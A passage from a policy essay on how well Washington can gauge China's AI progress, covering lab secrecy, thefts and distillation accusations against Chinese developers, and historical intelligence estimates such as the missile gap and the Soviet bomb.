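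Beijing could have learned even this from public news reports. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of Mills's article, came out 44 minutes after the original.

Mills also reports a debate about whether the companies should keep all future frontier models for internal use. If they did, the public American frontier would stop moving, and Chinese developers would eliminate the published lag by catching up with it, even if they were no closer to the internal models.

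The US government may not have a clear view of American companies' progress either. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview, but companies mostly choose what to share and when. Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, made this complaint in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She wants companies to disclose test results and how far they have automated their own research.

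Toner's colleague Andrew Lohn thinks holding models back also makes them more attractive to thieves. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) says nobody in China can try Mythos, so "they have to steal it" to learn what it can do. That is a little too strong, since Anthropic published more than 240 pages about the model, including its scores on many benchmarks. But a cautious agency would not want to rely on tests the developer had chosen.

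This kind of secrecy would matter much more in a fast takeoff. *AI 2027* implies an overall pace of progress in August 2027 of about 13 times normal. At that pace, a company that kept a model in-house for three and a half months would hide nearly four years of ordinary progress.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A thief may be able to steal an algorithmic secret just by remembering a remark, whereas moving a model's weights out of a data centre may set off an alarm. Toner says the typical secret is a few sentences long, perhaps only one. It might concern a model's design, the order of the training steps, practical know-how or an idea nobody has tried yet.

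DeepSeek chose to publish its main method for R1, but a researcher could have revealed it over dinner in one sentence, by saying that the model should attempt each problem 16 times and learn from its better answers. A listener at another company would still have had to work out the details and pay for the experiments, but he would have known which experiments to run.

When a secret leaks through conversation, the company still has it and no computer logs the exchange. Secrets also spread without spying when researchers change jobs. Dean estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American company have broad access to its methods.

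A rival's later use of the same method doesn't prove much either. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a regular cycle in which one developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and copy it. So a company that sees its own idea in a competitor's model can't easily tell whether the competitor stole it, hired someone who knew it or figured it out. The overlap that Allen described between DeepSeek's efficiency methods and those of American companies is not by itself evidence of theft.

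For *AI 2027*, Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the people with access to an American AI company's secrets were passing them to the other side, and that this would rise to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% is roughly the share he gives for the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. With 2,000 people having access by 2026, the company would have about 20 informants. The Manhattan Project is a reasonable starting point, but it is a single case from the 1940s, and a company would have no good way to check the estimate.

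### Documented cases

Toner lists three thefts. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, took large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips, while he worked there in 2022 and 2023. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

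Such cases are slow to become public. The New York Times reported the OpenAI breach in July 2024, at least six months after it happened. Authorities arrested Ding in 2024, and a court convicted him in January 2026, the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Investigators have evidence long before a conviction, but a committee with a two-month lead could not wait for a trial.

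Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that the United States was poorly prepared to counter spying on its AI labs. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn people away from tracking Chinese spies.

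Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, noted that intelligence targets now include many private companies. He also expects AI to help catch human spies by doing analysis that people can't. According to Defense One, the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it has for quantum research.

The witnesses were well placed to judge China's motives and the weakness of American defences. In Defense One's account, though, none of them described a spy caught in an AI company or estimated how many there might be. Their testimony makes Dean's figure of 20 informants more believable, but it doesn't establish that number or any other.

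### What a victim can know

In *AI 2027* the Americans recognise a theft by another state within a morning. Real victims have to find out whether someone took something, who it was, what they took, and whether they can use it. Toner's cases show how unevenly victims get these answers. The last row covers distillation, which is not theft in the ordinary sense but raises the same four questions.

| Case | Did someone take something? | Who? | What? | Can they use it? |
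|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | An attacker, unnamed in Toner's account | Details of how OpenAI develops its technology | Unclear |
| Google, 2022–23 | Yes | Linwei Ding | Confidential files, many about AI chips | Hard without an advanced chip factory |
| Mercor, 2026 | Yes | Hackers, unnamed in Toner's account | Four terabytes of data | Probably, for training AI |
| Anthropic, reported in 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Claude's answers in over 16 million interactions | Probably, but the benefit is unclear |

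Every row has a "yes" in the second column because nobody can list thefts that went unnoticed. The last column matters most for estimating a lag, but victims know the least about it. Toner points out that stolen chip designs have limited value to a thief who can't get the chips made, and one Taiwanese company owns almost all the factories that could make them. A stolen training method might save one developer months but be useless to another that had already thought of it.

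A thief who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run the model immediately and train it further. If China did this undetected, Washington's estimate of China's lag would be badly wrong. But if Washington knew which model China had taken, it would know that China had at least that model's ability, which would improve the estimate.

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a victim might not know about a theft or might not disclose it. The security professionals Dean polled largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

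A company that discovers a theft may also be slow to tell the government. When Lohn testified in April 2026, California and New York had laws with what he called generic demands for incident reporting. He suggested that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might direct AI developers to report breaches. Until companies have to report, officials who want to know what a rival has stolen depend on the victim to detect the theft and choose to disclose it.

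### The distillation accusations

The most public dispute over what China has taken concerns distillation, which a developer can carry out through ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for this, averaging about 670 interactions each. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations, and America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* adds xAI to the list.

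In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A House investigation found that Chinese users and firms kept gaining access to the models through intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International.

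On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced a joint report by the two House committees. It describes an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, including where those models came from and whether their developers had distilled American ones. One of the report's five findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The chairmen cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts.

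The report's table of contents also lists a classified annex, and Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees drew on classified briefings. The government may therefore have better evidence than it has published. But the annex's title does not indicate its subject, and the report's two public annexes cover Zhipu's links to the Chinese military and state support for AI developers, so the classified one may have little to do with distillation.

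Chinese officials reject the accusations in general terms. A spokesman for the embassy in Washington answered the April memo by objecting to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and saying China takes intellectual property seriously, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. By August, Beijing was accusing the Americans of "AI hegemonism" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). DeepSeek has been more specific about R1. Its researchers said the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model would have contained some AI-written text, according to Scientific American's article on the R1 paper.

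A company whose model is distilled has unusually good records of what was taken, because its own model wrote all of it. Anthropic can read all 16 million exchanges, but it can't see what the three companies did with them.

How much distillation helps is therefore a matter of opinion, and Congress heard two opinions within a week. Mahmood, in *Written Testimony*, told the Select Committee that Chinese successes should increasingly be seen as part of a state-backed campaign of theft. Toner told the Senate that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up, that it can't be used to steal a whole model, and that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Toner's view fits the public evidence better, because the accounts show only that Chinese companies valued the answers, not that most of their progress came from them.

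The disagreement matters for forecasting. A developer can distil only a model that it can query, so one that depended on distillation would always trail the latest American release, and would slow down if American companies kept their best models in-house. That restriction would hardly affect a developer that relied mostly on its own research. An American official who misjudged how much Chinese developers depend on distillation could misjudge the next year of Chinese progress, even while knowing exactly how good the current Chinese models were.

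Distillation may also distort the measured lag. Kratsios warned that distilled models can appear to roughly match American ones on selected benchmarks. That would be another reason for Chinese models to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen, though tuning for public benchmarks would have the same effect.

Some of the evidence about how Chinese organisations use the outputs of American AI models comes from papers the users wrote themselves. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, analysed more than 60 of them.

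### Who can see more

China probably has an easier time than the United States learning about its rival's unreleased models and secrets. American companies have looser security, their employees talk to reporters, and they publish long documents about models they won't sell. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold adds that China's leading AI firms have close ties to the government and must help it when asked, and that Chinese security services face far fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. These conditions make it harder for an American agency to recruit a researcher in Hangzhou.

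The United States can study its rival's released models more easily than China can. Anyone can download most of the best Chinese models, inspect their internals and read the accompanying papers, whereas China can only send questions to the best American models and record the answers. American analysts may therefore understand China's released models better than Chinese analysts understand American ones. They may still know less about upcoming Chinese models than Chinese analysts know about upcoming American ones.

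The public record probably exaggerates China's advantage. The United States tries the spies it catches in open court and its newspapers report the break-ins, so Chinese successes come to light. American successes in China would stay secret unless something went wrong. An unnamed official claimed to know which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had trained on and roughly where they were, which suggests that American agencies have some sources. But knowing about chips doesn't mean knowing about models, because the history of smuggling gives agencies ways to trace chips that they don't have for ideas.

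The committee in *AI 2027* needs to know about China's unreleased models, where American intelligence is likely to be weakest. As long as Chinese companies compete for users by releasing models quickly, their best in-house model probably isn't far ahead of their best public one. A single national project with no customers to win would not have this reason to release its models.

### If Chinese companies stopped publishing

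American knowledge of Chinese AI depends heavily on Chinese companies releasing open models, which they could stop doing. They have reasons to continue. According to the two House committees, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and open models win users abroad. But the committees also say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

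Dean expected Chinese developers to stay open as long as they were clearly behind, because they gained more from sharing than they gave away. He forecast that they would become secretive in 2027, once stolen weights had brought them close to the frontier and they had methods the Americans might want. If he is right, Washington would lose its best source of information just as the lag became short enough to matter.

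The change could come in stages. A company might first stop publishing weights but keep selling access to its models. Alibaba already does this with some models, and so far it hasn't concealed any remarkable capabilities. Its closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 151.6. Testers could still measure a closed model's capabilities by sending it questions, but it would be harder to look inside the model or remove its safeguards, and they would have to trust that the developer was serving everyone the same version.

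If Beijing then cut off foreign customers, American testers would need someone in China to ask the questions for them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using roughly the same method now to get access to American models. Using a go-between would probably work for a chatbot with millions of Chinese users, but it wouldn't help with a model that only the developer's staff could use.

At that point the published lag would mislead. Suppose the last public Chinese model was five months behind when it came out, and Chinese companies then released nothing for six months. The best public Chinese model would now match an American one that was 11 months old, so anyone following the benchmarks would see China falling steadily behind. The true lag might be two months or ten, or China might have taken the lead.

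Analysts would still have chip counts, intercepted messages and whatever people in the companies told them. Scher, writing about how to enforce a ban on AI research, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, and recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, with rewards and asylum for their families. Washington could learn more from an afternoon with a researcher who had left a closed Chinese project than from a year of satellite images, though her knowledge would start to go out of date the day she left.

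## How well intelligence agencies have judged foreign technology before

If Chinese companies stopped publishing, American agencies would have to judge Chinese AI much as they once judged Soviet weapons, from photographs, intercepted messages and a few informants. Historians and official inquiries have compared many of those judgements with the truth. The record is imprecise and probably makes the agencies look worse than they were, because governments investigate failures in public but keep quiet about successes that might expose a source.

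### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project started as a race against Germany, which largely gave up on a bomb just as the Americans sped up. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists were as clever as American ones, but the Germans thought a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond Germany's means, and they kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

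By the end of 1943, British intelligence had correctly concluded that Germany had no large-scale atomic bomb programme. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, and it found the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, all too easy to follow. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there were definite reasons to doubt it.

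In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied team that followed the troops across Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Wellerstein finds that even Goudsmit wanted confirmation at the time. Groves was apparently not satisfied until the Allies held the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945, more than a year after the British had reached the right answer.

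Groves had a point, since failing to find a bomb project does not prove that there isn't one. But Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for him, because even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. Learning the truth also changed very little. By the end of 1944 the American project's scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos seem to have realised that they were no longer racing Germany, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

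Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She gives the example that they accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere at the first nuclear test. The example is awkward because Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, had surrendered two months before that test.

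### The missile gap

American agencies made a larger error about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched two satellites that autumn. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that ICBMs were in mass production, and by June CIA analysts had accepted his claim as fact.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the agencies' projections with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The September 1961 figures in the table come from the declassified estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961).

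| Soviet ICBM launchers in | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force view, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The first projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, although the analysts behind it knew a good deal about the missile. A panel of outside experts had estimated the missile's weight correctly and its thrust approximately. The panel had also expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959. It counted only 25 and rightly concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme.

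Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of these missiles. The missile was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, so the leaders were waiting for a better one. The analysts saw the tests continue and took this as a sign that deployment would follow. They based the low end of their estimate on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

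The agencies also had evidence against a large force but could not agree on what it meant. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Yet when the agencies pooled their lists of about 95 suspected launch locations, they could confirm only the test range. This baffled the CIA, while the Air Force thought everyone was looking in the wrong places.

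Parkinson and Potter note that the dissents from the next estimate, in August 1960, suited each military service's short-term interests. The Air Force, which operated America's own bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, which were also the closest to the truth, but it is hard to know how much credit they deserve because low numbers suited their interests.

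Satellites and a spy settled the question of the missile gap. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, told his British and American handlers that the gap was a hoax. His word alone was not enough to change the agencies' view, but that summer satellites photographed two ICBM complexes, and in September the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. They also forecast 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, nearly two years ahead, although they had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250, but the true number was 91.

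### The Soviet bomb

The CIA made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts from October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. As they studied the question further, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 they thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953, five years away. The Soviet Union tested its bomb 14 months later, on 29 August 1949.

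Steury finds that the forecast was repeated five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, found a paper that repeated the forecast three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced the test.

The analysts were mostly nuclear scientists and engineers, and they relied on physical limits in their estimates. Prewar geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up the supply elsewhere, and Western countries restricted exports of the equipment needed to process the ore. In March 1948 the analysts assumed that the controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment.

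They had good evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. At that rate the plant made roughly 70 to 120 times as much as the whole United States. Nobody needed so much calcium of that purity except to make uranium metal, and a second set of records showed three railway wagons of it leaving for a known Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that this much calcium implied two large reactors. But they thought the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for two, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly.

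A human source seems to have encouraged them. The July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, includes a report that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer. The report may well have been true, but leaders in a hurry are often unhappy with the pace of a project, so their unhappiness is weak evidence of how far along it is.

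British intelligence used the same uranium figures as the Americans and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, an error of about 16 months, compared with nearly four years for the American forecast. Air samples showed both governments their mistake within weeks of the test. Some senior American officials still would not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw other intelligence, Rehman notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute.

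Some of the evidence was also public. Two researchers at RAND later showed that the Soviet Union had begun atomic work at about the same time as the United States, and Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that they learned most of this from Soviet scientific periodicals. Fist and Zegart want governments to read this kind of evidence. Reading it would have corrected the belief that Soviet scientists had started late, but it could not have shown when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, because open publication on atomic energy had stopped when the war began.

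### The spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union learned about the American bomb from people who were helping to build it. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. According to the Lyncean Group, a science discussion club, this espionage may have made the first Soviet bomb very similar to the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. A satellite could not have revealed the design, and the Americans did not publish it.

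Steury cites a CIA report from July 1950 as evidence that the agency still did not believe the Soviet Union had gained anything from its spies in the Manhattan Project. American analysts misjudged the value of the theft even though Fuchs had confessed, a British court had convicted him four months earlier, and the Soviet Union had a working bomb. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House recognises a theft within a morning.

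Steury adds that Hiroshima helped Soviet scientists without any spying, because it proved that a bomb was possible. An AI developer gives its rivals the same kind of help whenever it announces what a new model can do.

### Germ weapons and empty warehouses

After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a large programme to make them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation.

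Western governments had suspicions but did not know the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The organisation dated from the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive, so most of it had stayed hidden for about 15 years. A second senior scientist defected in 1992 and gave more detail. Many of the CIA's reports on the subject are still secret, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the agency had estimated.

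The Soviet Union also misjudged the United States, partly because of American deception. In the late 1960s the US government spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* discusses a book by historians who call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons. Arnold worries that China might pretend to be behind in AI, but a government that pretended to be ahead could do more damage by giving its rival a reason to hurry.

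In Iraq, the agencies reported a weapons programme that did not exist. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited intelligence that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear programme and possessed chemical and biological weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate put his stock of chemical agents at 100 to 500 tonnes. He had almost none, apart from shells left over from the 1980s, but it took an invasion and a long search to establish this.

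The presidential inquiry, usually called the WMD Commission, concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about these weapons. It blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis, and the agencies' failure to make clear how much they had assumed. The last fault is the most relevant to takeover scenarios, because an official who is told only that a rival is "two months behind" cannot tell whether an informant supplied the number or an analyst derived it from chip counts and a guess about algorithms.

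### Fordow and Huawei's phone

The detection of Iran's Fordow plant is one of the better-known successes. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials said they had followed the site for several years. Iran had told international inspectors about it only a few days earlier, and no centrifuges were running yet.

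Western agencies found an underground enrichment plant in a hostile country while there was still time to act, which lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran. But the agencies had several years to find it, and they understood fairly well what such a plant is for.

Huawei's 2023 phone is harder to judge. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, aiming to keep Chinese factories at about the 14-nanometre generation of chips (smaller numbers are more advanced). In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone that outside engineers took apart and found to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, who was visiting China the week the phone went on sale, later told Congress that she was upset and had seen no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers.

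No agency has published what it expected, so the size of the error is unknown. Engineers had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine a year earlier, so the chip itself should not have been a shock. The surprise was that SMIC could make enough 7-nanometre chips for a popular phone.

### Where agencies do well and badly

The cases mostly support the common view that intelligence agencies are better at counting large objects than at judging research or intentions. Once satellites were working, the agencies counted Soviet launchers quite well. Their earlier estimate of the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe was also about right. In September 1961 they kept their figure of 250–300 medium-range launchers almost unchanged and had more confidence in it.

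They did worse when they had to judge what the missiles could do. In a 1963 estimate, since declassified and published by the U.S. State Department, analysts admitted that the SS-8, which they had thought might be a very large missile, carried about as much as the previous model. In the 1970s, when the United States could already count Soviet silos by satellite, many Americans feared that Soviet ICBMs could destroy most American missiles in their silos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) summarises research finding that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that this danger never existed.

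Forecasting also required judging what Soviet leaders wanted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American analysts during the 1960s underestimated future ICBM numbers by about as many launchers as they had previously overestimated them. They had not realised how much the leadership would sacrifice to match the United States. Their near-term forecasts were better because launchers about to become operational were already under construction.

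The Soviet bomb is the main exception. Analysts counted only the uranium ore they knew about, and they trusted that count over a direct clue about what the Soviet Union was making. Because ore is physical, the count looked like their most solid evidence. An analyst who starts from known Chinese chips and ignores smuggled ones could make the same mistake.

A well-placed human source can reveal more than any other method. Fuchs and Pasechnik knew things that no camera could have shown, and Penkovsky supplied thousands of pages of secret documents. However, governments rarely acted on a human source alone. Groves did not accept the British view of the German project until his own people had seized its equipment, and the CIA wanted photographs to corroborate Penkovsky's information.

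Iraq shows why intelligence agencies were right to be careful with defectors' claims. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile germ laboratories, and his story became part of the American case for war. Agencies also can't control when a good source comes forward. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program, defected in 1989, and his information would have been much more useful to the West a decade earlier.

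### Has the West overestimated Chinese AI?

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken control of developing human-level AI, and wants a dedicated intelligence office to track China's progress. She fears that a false belief in a close race would push the project to take risks, and writes that there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

Her only example is the panic over DeepSeek's R1. She notes that later analysis found R1 performed roughly as existing trends predicted. That is a fair criticism of the panic, but it covers only what people thought after the release. If trends did predict R1, the officials it surprised had been underestimating Chinese AI, which is the opposite of her claim.

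So one example, half of which points the other way, does not establish a consistent bias. Older cases can't either, because they include large errors in both directions and historians tend to write about the large ones. But overestimates tended to follow a shock, such as the discovery of fission, Sputnik or the attacks of September 2001, when agencies had little direct evidence. Underestimates tended to come from trusting that a barrier would slow the rival. Analysts expected export controls and a shortage of ore to delay Stalin's bomb, and American officials expected export controls to hold back China's chipmakers.

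There are too few cases to be sure of this, but it fits both halves of the DeepSeek episode. If it is right, the same government could make either mistake about China, depending on whether the latest news was a new export rule or an impressive Chinese model.

Agencies may also have a reason to overestimate deliberately. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how Cold War analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case, because an underestimate could bring disaster and they thought an overestimate would only lead to excessive precautions. With AI, an overestimate can itself be dangerous if a project abandons safety checks because it believes its rival is close behind.

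Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the intelligence office strictly separate from the teams building AI, so that nobody can exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The Air Force's missile estimates are good evidence for this advice. In *AI 2027*, the committee that votes on whether to slow AI development includes leaders of OpenBrain, the company that would have to slow down.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

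Private companies do most of the work in AI, which makes an analyst's job easier in some ways. The scientists of the Manhattan Project and its Soviet equivalent worked in what Rehman calls "monastic, state-imposed isolation". Chinese AI companies are far more open, and analysts can download some of their models.

That openness may not last. Steury writes that the CIA's nuclear analysts were also optimistic at first that they could follow Soviet work through published papers. By March 1948, the agency's field reports claimed that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

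AI tests are also harder to observe than missile tests. The panel that assessed the Soviet missile programme relied largely on counting test flights, which covered thousands of miles and which American equipment could track, but a developer tests an unreleased AI model inside its own building. Deploying a model is easier to hide too. A force of 500 missiles required a large construction workforce, whereas a company can deploy a new model on chips it already owns without any change visible in satellite photographs.

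Time is probably the biggest difference. The belief in a missile gap lasted nearly four years, and American agencies needed a new kind of satellite to correct it. Groves took more than a year to accept what the British had told him about Germany. Only the Soviet bomb test led to a correction within weeks.

Cold War governments could also tolerate much less precise estimates than governments tracking AI can. In September 1961, even with help from satellites and Penkovsky, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The true number that summer was about four. The error did no harm, because even 25 missiles were far too few for a successful surprise attack on American forces. If analysts were wrong by the same proportion about DeepCent, they could place it two months behind when it was less than two weeks behind.
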